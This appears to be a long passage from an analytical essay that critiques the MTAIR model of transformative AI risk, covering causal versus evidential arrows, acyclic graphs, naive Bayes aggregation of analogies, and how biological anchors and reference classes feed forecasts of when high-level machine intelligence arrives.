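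A less obvious example concerns brain emulation, which means running a detailed model of a brain on a computer. The team assumed that the more computation the brain performs, the finer the detail an emulation would need, because much of the important processing would then happen at small scales. The arrow runs from the total amount of computation to the scale, even though the small-scale processing would explain the high total.

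| Arrow | Reason for it | Would changing the first change the second? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of computing → computing available to a project | A budget buys more when prices fall | Yes |
| Race to HLMI → project budgets | Competitors spend more | Yes |
| Timeline to HLMI → safety research ready in time | A later date leaves more time for research | Yes |
| Type of HLMI → breakthroughs still needed | Deep learning would probably need fewer than brain emulation | Yes, if developers can choose the type |
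| Timeline to HLMI → breakthroughs still needed | An early date suggests that little remains to discover | No |
| Computation the brain performs → detail an emulation needs | A high total suggests much processing at small scales | No |
| Small genome suggests a simple brain → weight on the estimate based on the genome | The estimate makes more sense if the brain's design is simple | Only in the calculation |

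The timeline appears twice in the first column, once with a causal arrow and once with an evidential one. When a user changes that node, the change passes along both arrows.

### Why an arrow can point either way

A backwards arrow can be sound for forecasting. In an invented example with 1,000 possible futures, few breakthroughs remain in 400 and many remain in the other 600. HLMI arrives early in 70% of the futures with few breakthroughs remaining and in 20% of those with many.

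| | Short timeline | Long timeline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few breakthroughs | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| Many breakthroughs | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Someone can fill in this table row by row, starting with the breakthroughs and then asking how likely a short timeline is in each case. That corresponds to an arrow from breakthroughs to timeline. They can also go column by column. The timeline is short in 400 futures, and few breakthroughs remain in 280 of those, or 70%. It is long in 600, and few breakthroughs remain in 120 of those, or 20%. (The percentages are the same in both directions only because of the numbers in this example.) This second method corresponds to MTAIR's arrow, and it produces the same four counts:

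P(few) × P(short | few) = P(short) × P(few | short) = 0.28

The team needed the second direction because it wanted to estimate the number of breakthroughs from its timeline forecast, and Analytica passes information only along the arrows.

In a larger graph, reversing an arrow is not always harmless. *A Transformational Characterization of Equivalent Bayesian Network Structures* (2013) gives the exact condition. Reversing a single arrow from X to Y leaves an equivalent graph, one that can represent the same probability distributions, if and only if the arrow is "covered". *Less Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025) restates the definition:

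parents of Y = parents of X, plus X itself

X and Y must have exactly the same inputs, apart from the arrow between them. A lone arrow between two nodes always passes, because neither node has any other inputs.

Martin and Eth list four inputs to the number of breakthroughs in MTAIR's model: the timeline, the type of HLMI, the hard paths hypothesis, and the difficulty of marginal improvements. The timeline depends on project budgets, among much else, but budgets are not on the list, and leaving them out can distort a forecast.

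To see how, suppose that a large government project exists in half of the 1,000 futures, independently of how many breakthroughs remain. If few remain, HLMI arrives early in 90% of futures with the project and 50% without it. If many remain, the figures are 35% and 5%. These average out to the same 70% and 20% as before. But early arrival is now weaker evidence of few remaining breakthroughs when the project exists, because the project may explain it. Given early arrival, the chance that few breakthroughs remain is 63% with the project and 87% without it. A model whose only arrow into the breakthroughs node comes from the timeline has to put that chance at 70% in both cases.

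The error appears once a user learns whether the project exists. If it does, the chance of a short timeline is 57%, and the model gives a 48.5% chance that few breakthroughs remain. If it doesn't, the model gives 31.5%. Both figures should be 40%, since the project doesn't affect how much is left to discover. An extra arrow from the budget to the breakthroughs would fix this, because the timeline and the breakthroughs would then both have the budget as an input, and the arrow between them would be covered. The table would have to be larger, with a separate estimate for every combination of timeline and budget. In MTAIR, the type of HLMI might carry some of the missing information, since available computing affects which type comes first, but it is unlikely to carry all of it.

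*Illustrating Causal Models*, a textbook chapter, points out that the strongest claims in a causal graph come from the arrows its author leaves out. In the chapter's graph of cuts to welfare programmes, no path connects conservative politicians to the structure of the programmes they inherit, which implies that whether conservatives govern is independent of that structure.

The MTAIR team didn't intend every missing arrow as a claim of independence. When Johnston asked whether Analytica handles a missing arrow that doesn't reflect a real independence better than a Bayesian network does, Manheim pointed to the formulas that a modeller can write between nodes. But if no formula connects two nodes, even indirectly, the simulation draws them independently, whether the team judged them unrelated, wanted to avoid clutter, or never considered the connection.

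### What changes when somebody acts

The fewer breakthroughs remain, the greater the chance of a "discontinuity", a very large and sudden jump in AI capabilities around the time of HLMI. For this step, Martin and Eth assumed that the remaining breakthroughs are all about the same size. The reasoning applies when software is the last obstacle to HLMI. It also assumes that there are no "missing gears", parts without which the rest hardly works. For example, a brain emulation that is 99% complete may have far less than 99% of the abilities of a finished one.

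Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a discontinuity is 50% if few breakthroughs remain and 10% if many do. Then a discontinuity occurs in 200 of the 400 futures with few breakthroughs remaining and 60 of the 600 with many, which is 26% of all 1,000 futures. The chance is 38% among futures with a short timeline and 18% among those with a long one.

Now suppose a government adopts a policy that delays HLMI and does nothing else. Every future then has a long timeline, but the policy has not changed how many breakthroughs remain. The 280 futures that had few breakthroughs and a short timeline now have few breakthroughs and a long timeline, and each still has a 50% chance of a discontinuity. The overall chance is still 26%. A user who switched to the 18% because every timeline is now long would credit the policy with an eight-percentage-point reduction that didn't happen.

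The general formula for interventions shows where the error enters. A Bayesian network ordinarily multiplies one term for each node, the probability of its value given its parents. If the arrows are causal, a second formula covers what happens when someone sets node i to the value v:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(xᵢ = v)) = ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ P(xⱼ | parents of xⱼ), when xᵢ = v, and 0 otherwise

This "truncated" formula keeps every term except the one for the node that someone has set, because that node's usual causes no longer determine it. In the example, someone sets the timeline to "long".

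If the arrows run from breakthroughs to timeline and from breakthroughs to discontinuity, dropping the timeline's term leaves the breakthroughs at their original 40% and 60%:

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26

If they run from timeline to breakthroughs to discontinuity, as in MTAIR, the formula keeps the term for breakthroughs given a long timeline:

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18

Both graphs fit the 1,000 futures exactly, so counting more futures would never show which answer is right. Deciding between them takes an assumption about causes. Bareinboim (2025), in a technical report on causal inference, describes an "engine" that takes in a causal question, some data and a model of the assumptions, and determines whether the data and assumptions are enough to answer the question. A user of MTAIR would have to supply the causal assumptions for each arrow, from the written explanations or from their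 own judgement.

Real policies rarely just delay HLMI. In their comments on the model, Martin and Eth explained that the breakthroughs node counts every breakthrough along whichever path developers take, and that researchers can probably trade new ideas against extra computing power. A cap on computing might therefore delay HLMI and also make developers find more breakthroughs on the way. Some of the reduction from 26% could then be real, but the real reduction would equal eight points only by coincidence, because the 18% is not an estimate of the risk under such a cap.

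A ban on building HLMI while chips kept improving could have the opposite effect. It might create a hardware overhang, in which far more computing power is available than the first HLMI needs, so its owners can quickly copy it, speed it up or enlarge it. In MTAIR, an overhang alone doesn't produce a discontinuity, because developers might use up the spare capacity gradually. But if a discontinuity happens for another reason, the overhang makes it much larger. A cap and a ban could thus delay HLMI by the same ten years but have opposite effects on the danger, and a user who only sets the timeline to "long" can't distinguish between them.

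The arrow out of the timeline is causal. MTAIR compares the date of HLMI with the date by which safety research will be ready, so a delay does help. Suppose that the research is ready in 30% of futures with a short timeline and 60% of those with a long one, and that a catastrophe happens whenever there is a discontinuity and the research isn't ready. Before the policy, the chance of catastrophe is about 15%. With the delay it falls to 10.4%, which is the 26% chance of a discontinuity times the 40% chance that the research isn't ready. Someone who read all the arrows as causal would calculate 7.2%. Their error would be hard to notice because they would be right that the policy lowers the risk, but they would think it does so by 7.8 percentage points instead of 4.6.

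### Why the graph has no loops

MTAIR's graph can't include both arrows, one from timeline to breakthroughs for forecasting and one from breakthroughs to timeline for policy, because they would form a loop and the graph is acyclic. Analytica would need to know either the timeline or the breakthroughs before it could calculate the other.

The loop would also make the probability formula invalid. In the example, multiplying the two sets of conditional probabilities gives 0.49 for few breakthroughs and a short timeline, 0.06 for each of the mixed cases, and 0.64 for many breakthroughs and a long timeline. These add up to 1.25, but the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1. A forecaster can leave out the second arrow without losing information, because the 1,000 futures already determine the percentages in both directions, but someone choosing a policy needs that arrow.

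The ban on loops also prevents the model from representing feedback in the world. The team conceded that an acyclic model "doesn't handle feedback loops well" and gave examples that the model leaves out. AI systems short of HLMI might raise GDP, which would raise the budgets for building better AI. Spending on hardware might lower hardware costs through larger factories and greater experience, or raise them through higher demand, and those costs affect how much people spend. A common way around this is to give each variable a separate node for each year, so that AI in 2030 affects GDP in 2031, which affects AI in 2032.

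MTAIR's graph can't contain loops, so it represents the most important feedback loop in the debate, in which better AI produces better AI, as a single node called "Intelligence Explosion". The node has separate conditions for software and hardware, which are a reasonable substitute for the loop. But *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* acknowledges that these conditions miss the case in which neither software nor hardware could keep accelerating alone but the two together could.

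A small invented model shows how that could happen. Let S be the quality of software and H the quality of hardware, both starting at 1, and suppose that each improves at the rate

S^0.6 × H^0.6

If hardware stays at 1, software improves at a rate of S^0.6, which is slower than exponential growth, and is about 16 times better after five units of time. Hardware does the same if software stays at 1, so both of MTAIR's routes would give the answer "no". If the two improve together, S and H stay equal and each grows at a rate of S^1.2. Under the equation, both then reach infinity after five units of time. "No" would therefore be the wrong answer, even though physical limits would stop the growth long before then.

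Some of the team's reasoning is also circular. The model can make very short timelines less likely on the grounds that, if HLMI were close, AI would already be causing more disruption. This argument is weaker if a discontinuity in AI research is likely, because HLMI could then arrive without that earlier disruption. So a higher chance of a discontinuity makes a short timeline more believable, a short timeline suggests that few breakthroughs remain, and few remaining breakthroughs make a discontinuity more likely. A person can adjust these views until they fit together. An acyclic graph needs two separate estimates of the chance of a discontinuity, one at the start of this chain and one at the end, and users could give them incompatible values.

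### When a forecast is enough

The best defence of MTAIR's arrows is that the model was built first to represent what people believe. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the last post in the series, describes how this would work in a field where nobody disputes the structure of the uncertainties. Experts would correct the graph until it was a "representation of the joint distribution" that matched their views, add probabilities, and run the simulation to produce forecasts. A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of outcomes, as the table of 1,000 futures does, and it has no direction. So the modellers can draw each arrow whichever way makes the estimates easiest to supply, as long as they include all the arrows that choice requires.

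Evidential arrows also let the team include arguments that a purely causal graph would have to leave out. For example, learning something about the brain can be a good reason to expect marginal improvements in intelligence to be easy or difficult, even though it doesn't cause them to be either. People in the debate often rely on such reasons.

A forecast can even be enough for some decisions. Suppose a grant-maker must choose between two projects, neither of which will affect when or how HLMI arrives. One prepares for a discontinuity and is worth 10 if it happens and 1 if it doesn't. The other is worth 4 either way. At the overall 26% chance of a discontinuity, the first project has an expected value of about 3.3, so the second is better. If the grant-maker then learns that the timeline is short, the chance rises to 38% and the first project's expected value rises to about 4.4, making it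 the better choice. The backwards arrow is useful here in the same way that the barometer is useful to the sailor deciding whether to leave harbour.

The defence fails when the decision changes something further up the graph and an evidential arrow lies between that change and the outcome. This can happen even if the user never changes the timeline node directly. Suppose a government taxes computer chips. The cost of computing rises, projects can afford less of it, and HLMI arrives later. The arrows up to this point are causal, and the model could estimate the delay reasonably well. The next arrow leads from the later date to a larger number of remaining breakthroughs, and from there to a lower chance of a discontinuity. The model would treat the delay as evidence about how hard HLMI is to build, even though the tax caused the delay.

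*Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* concedes that long-term forecasts about AI are extremely unreliable, but maintains that people still need best guesses "for decision purposes". For some decisions, though, experts would have to answer a different question. An expert who agreed with the table above would give a 20% chance that few breakthroughs remain if HLMI turns out to arrive late, but a 40% chance if governments had deliberately delayed it. Both answers are correct, but MTAIR's arrow from the timeline to the breakthroughs can represent only the first.

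## How do arguments by analogy become probabilities?

Nearly all the arrows in MTAIR's module "Analogies and General Priors on Intelligence" are evidential. The module comes near the start of the model and turns findings from other fields into probabilities for later modules to use.

### What goes in and what comes out

The team drew on five areas that might resemble HLMI: human evolution, machine learning, human culture, the history of AI, and the brain. The table lists the main claims from each. The last column shows whether each claim, if true, makes it more or less likely that small further gains in intelligence will be easy around the level of HLMI.

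| Area | Claim | Gains look |
|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | Selection for intelligence was not hugely stronger in human ancestors than in earlier primates | Easier |
| Human evolution | Intelligence rose at an accelerating rate up to *Homo sapiens* | Easier |
| Machine learning | Recent systems gain abilities quickly with more computing power | Easier |
| Machine learning | Its success suggests that the basic algorithms of intelligence are simple | Easier |
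| Machine learning | Citations are no more concentrated than in other fields | Harder |
| Human culture | The scientific method suddenly gave people far more control over nature | Easier |
| Human culture | Human science has limits that AI would not share, such as slow and imprecise language | Easier |
| Human culture | Organisations waste much of their members' intelligence | Easier |
| History of AI | General methods that use more computing power win in the long run | Easier |
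| The brain | The small genome suggests a simple design | Easier |
| The brain | The neocortex is uniform, or its neuron count predicts intelligence | Easier |
| The brain | Small, random changes can greatly improve human thinking | Easier |

The argument from evolution starts from the usual assumption that human ancestors gained intelligence much faster than earlier primates did. If natural selection favoured intelligence about as strongly as before, the problems it had to solve can't have been getting much harder. If selection for intelligence suddenly became far stronger, that alone might explain the faster gains. Even then, an acceleration that continued up to *Homo sapiens* would be some evidence that gains don't become rapidly harder near the human level. The team warned that evolution may be a poor guide to AI because, for example, language came very late in the human lineage, whereas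 AI systems have dealt with it from a much earlier stage.

The claims about culture can support opposite conclusions about how easily AI could improve. If having to talk to one another holds human scientists back, a machine without that limit might improve easily. But the team pointed out that even early AI systems lack the limit, so AI may have used up this advantage before it reaches HLMI.

Some small changes to the brain suggest that its design could be improved. Stimulants, for example, sometimes improve people's thinking. If the human brain were already close to the best version of its design, a change as crude as a drug should almost always make it worse.

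The general priors are beliefs someone may hold before looking at any of the five areas, such as beliefs about whether "general intelligence" is a coherent idea. The AI researcher François Chollet argued that all known minds are highly specialised, and that tuning the brain alone can't make a mind arbitrarily intelligent, just as speeding up the conveyor belt doesn't make a factory produce more.

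Two of the module's four outputs are the nodes on how difficult marginal improvements are around HLMI and beyond it. The other two are whether intelligence has an upper limit not far above the human level, and whether progress depends mainly on available intelligence or on something external, such as the time experiments take. Chollet's arguments bear most directly on the upper limit and the external obstacles. If minds can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, the team treats that as if there were an upper limit. External obstacles need not be physical. For example, to a brain emulation running a million times faster than a person, every ordinary computer would seem a million times slower.

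All four outputs help determine whether the model predicts an intelligence explosion or how fast growth will be without one. If there is no explosion, according to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, the model starts from how much economic growth sped up after the agricultural and industrial revolutions. It then adjusts the new growth rate upwards if improvements are easy and no limit is near, and downwards otherwise. The difficulty of improvements around HLMI also affects the number of breakthroughs remaining, so a mistake in the analogies module can distort several forecasts.

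### The naive Bayes classifier

For the two outputs about difficulty, the team used a naive Bayes classifier. This method reverses the question. Instead of asking how likely easy improvements are if the neocortex is uniform, it asks how likely a uniform neocortex would be in a world where improvements are easy, and how likely in a world where they are hard. The first answer divided by the second is the claim's likelihood ratio. The classifier multiplies the starting odds by one such ratio for each claim:

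P(easy | claims) / P(hard | claims) = P(easy) / P(hard) × P(claim 1 | easy) / P(claim 1 | hard) × … × P(claim n | easy) / P(claim n | hard)

The sailor can use the same formula. A 20% chance of a storm means odds of 1 to 4. A low reading is eight times as likely on a stormy day as on a calm one, so the odds become 8 to 4, or 67%, as before. Analytica doesn't reverse arrows by itself, so the team had to build this calculation into the model.

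Suppose, purely for illustration, that easy and hard improvements start out equally likely, and that the chance of a uniform neocortex is 0.8 if improvements are easy and 0.4 if they are hard. If the neocortex is uniform, the odds double and the probability of easy improvements rises to 0.67. If it isn't, the ratio is 0.2 to 0.6 and the probability falls to 0.25. A user who is 90% confident in the claim can average the two results. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the claim would be true in about 90% of the runs:

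0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.625

The team chose this method to keep the truth of a claim separate from its bearing on HLMI. This can also show why people disagree, or why they seem to agree. For example, a sceptic might be 95% sure that the neocortex is uniform but think it hardly matters, with likelihoods of 0.55 and 0.5. An enthusiast might be only 53% sure but think it matters a great deal, with likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2. Starting from even odds, both give easy improvements a probability of about 52%. A conclusive study of the neocortex would move the enthusiast to 80% or 20%, depending on the result, but leave the sceptic within three points of 50%.

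### When the user is unsure of a claim

The 90% in the example needs more care. The starting probability and the two likelihoods already imply a probability for the claim:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6

Giving the claim 90% contradicts those three numbers unless the 90% rests on information they leave out. It might come from a neuroscientist who has just reviewed the research, while an AI researcher supplied the likelihoods. The model can then treat the 90% as new information, and 0.625 is a reasonable answer. If one person gave all four numbers from the same knowledge, at least one of them must change. For example, likelihoods of 0.95 and 0.85 would fit a 90% claim, but the probability of easy improvements should then stay at 0.5 because the user has learned nothing new.

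The new 90% figure can be read in two ways. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) describes two rules for updating, named after Richard Jeffrey and Judea Pearl. Under Jeffrey's rule, 90% is the claim's final probability and already takes everything into account, which gives the 0.625. Under Pearl's rule, 90% means that the new evidence favours the claim by 9 to 1, and the user still has to combine it with the earlier 60%. This raises the probability of the claim to 93% and that of easy improvements to about 0.64.

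The difference is small here because the claim already started out fairly likely. If it had started at 10%, evidence favoring it 9 to 1 would raise it only to 50%, whereas Jeffrey's rule would still put it at 90%. Anyone who asks a neuroscientist for this number has to make clear whether they want the final probability of the claim or only the strength of the new evidence.

### Counting the same fact twice

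The classifier is "naive" because it assumes that the claims are independent once the difficulty of improvements is known. The formula still allows for two claims that are often true together because both are more likely in an easy world. The assumption fails if they also tend to be true together among easy worlds alone, or among hard ones. To test a pair of claims, a user can suppose that improvements are definitely easy and ask whether learning that one claim is true would still make the other more likely.

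Suppose three claims have likelihood ratios of 2, 1.5 and 1.5. From even odds, they give odds of 4.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.82. But if the two claims with a ratio of 1.5 restate one fact, only one of them should count. The odds are then 3 to 1 and the probability is 0.75. For claims that partly overlap, the second ratio should take the first claim as known:

P(claim 2 | easy, claim 1) / P(claim 2 | hard, claim 1)

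For a pure restatement this ratio is 1, so the second claim doesn't change the probability. Few experts could supply such ratios for every combination of claims. For just one of the two outputs, twelve yes-or-no claims need 24 likelihoods under the naive assumption and 8,190 without it. The naive assumption is an understandable shortcut, but it makes the choice of claims important.

Several of the module's claims about the brain may overlap. The team put the uniformity of the neocortex and the link between neuron count and intelligence into a single node, so they aren't counted separately. The small genome has its own node, even though a small genome has little room for detail and is therefore a reason to expect a uniform neocortex.

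The claim that machine learning reveals simple basic algorithms comes from a different area, but it may rest partly on the same fact. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis, that the brain learns all its significant mental algorithms, to Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has a simple, uniform architecture. Someone who sees the same kind of algorithm in machine learning because the cortex seems to use one would be counting the evidence from the cortex twice.

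In the comments, a team member suggested that the team should have included another claim, that human brains look much like those of other primates or mammals, only larger. This would overlap with the claim about neuron count. It would also overlap with the claims about evolution, because scaling up an existing design might explain how human ancestors gained intelligence so quickly.

Evidence can also be counted twice through the starting odds. These should represent someone's view before considering the analogies, but experts have known about evolution and the brain for years. Suppose an expert would have started at 50%, and the uniform neocortex has already raised that to 67%. If they enter 67% as their starting probability, the classifier doubles the odds again for the same evidence and returns 80%.

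*Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues, 2016) describes a related objection by the philosopher Paul Bartha, who argued that citing an analogy can't raise the probability of its conclusion because the facts behind the analogy are already background knowledge. The analogy can only show that the conclusion is plausible enough to deserve a non-negligible starting probability. *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation*, by contrast, allows support to range from plausibility to strong confirmation. The classifier can avoid Bartha's objection if experts answer as though they had not yet heard the facts, but this is hard to do. An expert who already knows that the neocortex is uniform may call it almost certain in both kinds of world, which shrinks the ratio to nearly 1.

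### What the likelihoods could mean

It is not obvious what it means to assign a probability of 0.8 to the neocortex being uniform "in a world where improvements are easy". Nobody can survey a sample of worlds to measure this as a frequency. A causal reading doesn't work either, because the uniformity of the neocortex and the ease of improving machines don't affect each other.

The most sensible reading is that the two facts might have a shared explanation. In *Confirmation Based on Analogical Inference*, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter (2019) use the example of an antiviral drug tested on rats. The rats' recovery is evidence that the drug will work in people, because the two immune systems share important features, even though it won't cause any human to recover. They point out that this shared structure works formally like a common cause, such as the air pressure that affects both the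 barometer and the storm.

For the neocortex and HLMI, the shared explanation might be that a simple learning algorithm is enough for general intelligence. Call this S. If S accounts for the whole connection, so that the neocortex has no further bearing on HLMI once S is known, the likelihood breaks into parts:

P(uniform | easy) = P(uniform | S) × P(S | easy) + P(uniform | not S) × P(not S | easy)

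Suppose the chance of a uniform neocortex is 0.8 if S is true and 0.4 if it is false, and the probability of S is 0.7 if improvements are easy and 0.3 if they are hard. The chance of a uniform neocortex is then 0.68 if improvements are easy and 0.52 if they are hard, a ratio of only about 1.3. Learning that the neocortex is uniform would therefore double the odds of S but raise the probability of easy improvements only from 50% to about 57%. An expert who gave 0.8 and 0.4 as the likelihoods for easy and hard improvements would have answered the question about S by mistake.

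Weak connections like this are easy to find, because almost any two things have something in common, even if it is only the Big Bang. Almost any finding could therefore slightly support almost any hypothesis, a problem Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter call "confirmation inflationism". In a naive Bayes classifier, slight support accumulates. Eleven of the twelve claims in the module's table favour easy improvements if they are true. If all eleven were true, and each was only 1.1 times as likely to be true if improvements are easy as if they are hard, they would raise the probability of easy improvements from 50% to 74%.

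A shared explanation also puts a ceiling on the total support that many similar findings can give. In the example, S starts at 50%, and easy improvements have a probability of 0.7 if S is true and 0.3 if it isn't. Even complete certainty about S would therefore raise the probability of easy improvements only to 70%. Dardashti and colleagues proved a general version of this result while studying experiments that use sound in fluids to imitate black holes. In terms of the example, the largest possible gain is:

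(1 − P(S)) × (P(easy | S) − P(easy | not S)) = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

With the values they plotted, and a starting probability above 50% for the shared assumption, the support levelled off after only three or four successful experiments. The naive formula doesn't limit the support in this way. Ten findings with a ratio of 1.3 would raise the probability of HLMI from 50% to about 94%, but if all ten bear on HLMI only through S, the correct probability is just under 70%.

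The shared-explanation model can also produce odd results. In *The Formal Structure(s) of Analogical Inference*, Gebharter reports that believing two systems are more alike sometimes reduces how much evidence from one supports a hypothesis about the other. The formula for the ceiling suggests one way this could happen. If a user is already 95% sure of S, further findings about the brain can add at most two percentage points.

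An expert can often easily judge whether an analogy counts for or against a claim. *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) notes that an analogy gives some support even if the relevant likelihood is only slightly higher in one case than in the other. But the classifier also needs the size of the difference, and few people know enough about both the cortex and HLMI to estimate it.

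Splitting the question in two would help. A neuroscientist could estimate how likely a uniform neocortex would be if the brain relied on one simple algorithm. That question runs from an explanation to what it would explain, and people find it easier to reason from cause to effect than from effect to cause, according to *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013). An AI researcher could then estimate how likely such an algorithm is if improvements around HLMI are easy. The second estimate would still be mostly a guess, but the neuroscientist would not have to make it.

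Experts may also have good reason not to give a single number. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) points out that when evidence is scarce, analysts can ask experts for something other than probabilities. An expert might say only that a uniform neocortex is between one and three times as likely in an easy world as in a hard one. If the neocortex is uniform and the starting odds are even, the probability of easy improvements is between 50% and 75%.

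## How are rival forecasting methods weighed against one another?

The outputs of the analogies module also affect MTAIR's estimate of when HLMI will arrive. The model combines three methods to make this estimate. One is an "inside view" based on specific technical pathways to HLMI. The other two are "outside views", which aren't based on how anyone would build HLMI.

### The earliest of seven pathways

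The team listed seven pathways:

- evolutionary algorithms
- deep learning much like that of 2021, with ordinary improvements
- hybrids of statistical learning and symbolic methods
- designs based on cognitive science
- emulation or simulation of a brain
- "neuromorphic" systems, which borrow the brain's low-level processes without copying a whole brain
- a catch-all for other methods

A pathway generally succeeds as soon as its developers have both the hardware and the software they need, and HLMI arrives when the first pathway succeeds:

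date of HLMI = earliest, over all pathways, of the later of (hardware ready, software ready)

If deep learning has its hardware in 2035 and its software in 2045, and brain emulation is ready in 2060, the answer is 2045.

The software dates are harder to estimate. For deep learning, the team asked mainly whether developers will have suitable training data, which depends on the hard paths hypothesis. Brain emulation needs scanning technology and neuroscience, and must overcome legal and social barriers. For the hybrid and cognitive-science pathways, the team didn't know how best to model the software and asked readers for ideas. For the catch-all pathway, the team noted that AI researchers had come up with about six plausible approaches in the 65 years since 1956, which suggests a 9% chance of a new one each year.

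Taking the earliest date introduces a bias known as the optimizer's curse. The most extreme of several uncertain estimates tends to have a large error in that direction. Suppose two pathways will both succeed in 2050, but each estimate is equally likely to be ten years early or ten years late. In three of the four possible combinations, at least one estimate is 2040, so the earliest date averages 2045. Requiring both hardware and software biases the date late instead, because the later estimate is used. If both will be ready in 2050 and their estimates have the same errors, the later date averages 2055.

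The team pointed out both biases, was unsure which was larger, and corrected for neither. Which is larger depends on how many pathways there are and whether their errors are independent. If every requirement will actually be ready in 2050 and all the errors are independent, the average forecast is about 2051 with two pathways and about 2043 with seven. But MTAIR's pathways rely on the same forecast of affordable computing. If all seven share one hardware error and only their software errors are independent, the average is almost exactly 2050. With seven pathways, at least one software estimate is nearly always early, so the date depends on the hardware estimate, which is equally likely to be early or late.

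If the pathways' errors are independent, splitting one pathway into two would make HLMI appear to arrive sooner. The boundaries between pathways are also partly subjective. One reader pointed out, for example, that an algorithm can be both symbolic and statistical.

The average of 2045 is a mistake only if the ten-year margin represents errors in the estimates. If it represents chance in the research itself, so that each pathway could succeed in either 2040 or 2060, then 2045 is the correct expectation. A node that holds a range of dates could represent either kind of uncertainty.

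### The five anchors

The team used five "anchors", most of them based on biology, to estimate how much computing HLMI needs. It adapted four from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines and added the extrapolation from deep learning. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, counts six hypotheses in Cotra's report because it lists three versions of the neural network anchor separately.

| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | What gives it more weight in MTAIR |
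|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Computing done by nervous systems since the first neurons, plus the cost of simulating their surroundings | Small gains in intelligence are hard around HLMI |
| Neural network | Training a network that uses about as much computing as a brain | No specific crux of its own |
| Human genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | The small genome suggests a simple brain |
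| Human lifetime | Computing a brain does from birth to adulthood, increased because evolution has "pre-trained" it | Neuroscience suggests a simple brain |
| Deep learning extrapolation | Extending the trend in test scores as computing grows | Human-level scores on current tests would amount to HLMI, and machine learning shows easy gains |

The model shifts weight towards the lower anchors if small gains around high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) are easy. The evolution anchor is by far the largest, but the team reduced it because engineers could use smaller populations and select for intelligence more directly than nature did. The team also allowed for increasing this anchor in case evolution on Earth was lucky.

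The neural network, genome and extrapolation anchors all depend on the "effective horizon length", which is roughly how long a system must run before its developers can tell whether a small change has improved it. Training takes much more computation if this is a year instead of a second. The team was unsure whether the computation needed rises in proportion to the length of the task. A 1,000-page book might take 100 times as long to write as a 10-page one, but learning to write it presumably doesn't take 100 times as much training.

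The weights let users express different views of deep learning. Someone who expects HLMI soon after computers match the brain can put most of the weight on the lifetime anchor and reject the hard paths hypothesis. A sceptic can accept that hypothesis, or put most of the weight on the evolution anchor and assume that evolution was extremely lucky. But the weights only divide a user's trust among the anchors on the list. They can't express the view of Yudkowsky, who distrusted the anchors and thought Cotra's whole method was flawed. In her report, Cotra set aside 10% for the possibility that every anchor was much too low.

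*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review from February 2026, traces how forecasts based on biological anchors changed. Cotra's original forecast centred on the 2050s, but by 2022 Cotra personally expected 2040. In 2023, Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox later put newer data into Davidson's model, the forecast moved to 2030.

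The main error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which researchers find ways to train equally good systems with less computing. Cotra had assumed about 30% a year, but the newer data showed about 200%. Because of this and smaller errors, "effective computing", which combines the amount of computing with algorithmic efficiency, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the weights on the anchors mattered much less. The highest and lowest anchors largely cancelled each other out, and keeping only the most plausible one would barely have changed the forecast.

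The review estimates that HLMI-like systems are about twelve factors of ten beyond GPT-3. At a constant growth rate of 3.6 times a year, that gap would take about 22 years to close, and at 10.7 times a year, about 12. An anchor that is ten times too high adds less than two years at either rate. MTAIR did include algorithmic progress, which it extrapolated from past trends and made faster if companies race or AI helps with the research. But its most elaborate cruxes about deep learning's computing needs concern the weights on the anchors, and a user who settled all of them correctly in 2021 could still have been wrong about the arrival date by a decade.

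### Two outside views

To compare HLMI with past developments, the team followed another report by Davidson and used two reference classes, or groups of supposedly similar cases. The first is ambitious scientific projects. In an example the team called "dubious", this class had two successes, nuclear energy and the internet, and one failure so far, a cure for cancer. That made two successes in about 88 years of serious effort, or 2.3% a year. The second class is the agricultural and industrial revolutions, two transformations in about 14 doublings of the world economy. At 3% annual growth, that is about 0.7% a year.

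The longer people try to build HLMI without success, the harder it probably is. The team therefore set the chance of success in any one year at

P = 1 / (Y + m)

where Y is the number of years people have already tried and m depends on the starting rate. For scientific projects, m is 44 and the count starts in 1956, so the chance in 2022 is 1/(66 + 44), or 0.9%. For the great transformations, m is 143 and the count starts around 1840, which gives 0.3%. Carrying the formula forward year by year gives a 21% chance of HLMI by the end of 2050 in the first case and 8% in the second. If hardware is the main driver of algorithmic progress, the model counts doublings of computing instead of years.

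The other outside view extends the trend in automation to 100%, or the trends in AI's subfields until enough subfields reach human level. The team hadn't settled how many are enough. If all of them must reach it, the forecast date is the latest one for any subfield. If half are enough, AI might still be unable to do the other half by the forecast date.

### What a weight means

The team's plan to base the weights on track records resembles the advice in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, which gives the example of choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. A visitor might consider online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own usual tastes, and give more weight to whichever tends to predict best. Diners can learn which source that is over many meals, but there are no earlier arrivals of HLMI to test forecasts against, so forecasters have to rely on how well each method predicted other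 technologies, which may not resemble HLMI.

Even when people agree on how much weight to give each forecasting method, they can combine the forecasts in two ways. Suppose one method gives 2035, another gives 2075, and each has a weight of 50%. Averaging the dates gives 2055, a year that neither method predicts. Mixing the forecasts instead keeps both dates and assigns each a 50% chance. Safety research expected to finish in 2045 would be ten years early according to the average, but would have a 50% chance of being ten years late according to the mixture.

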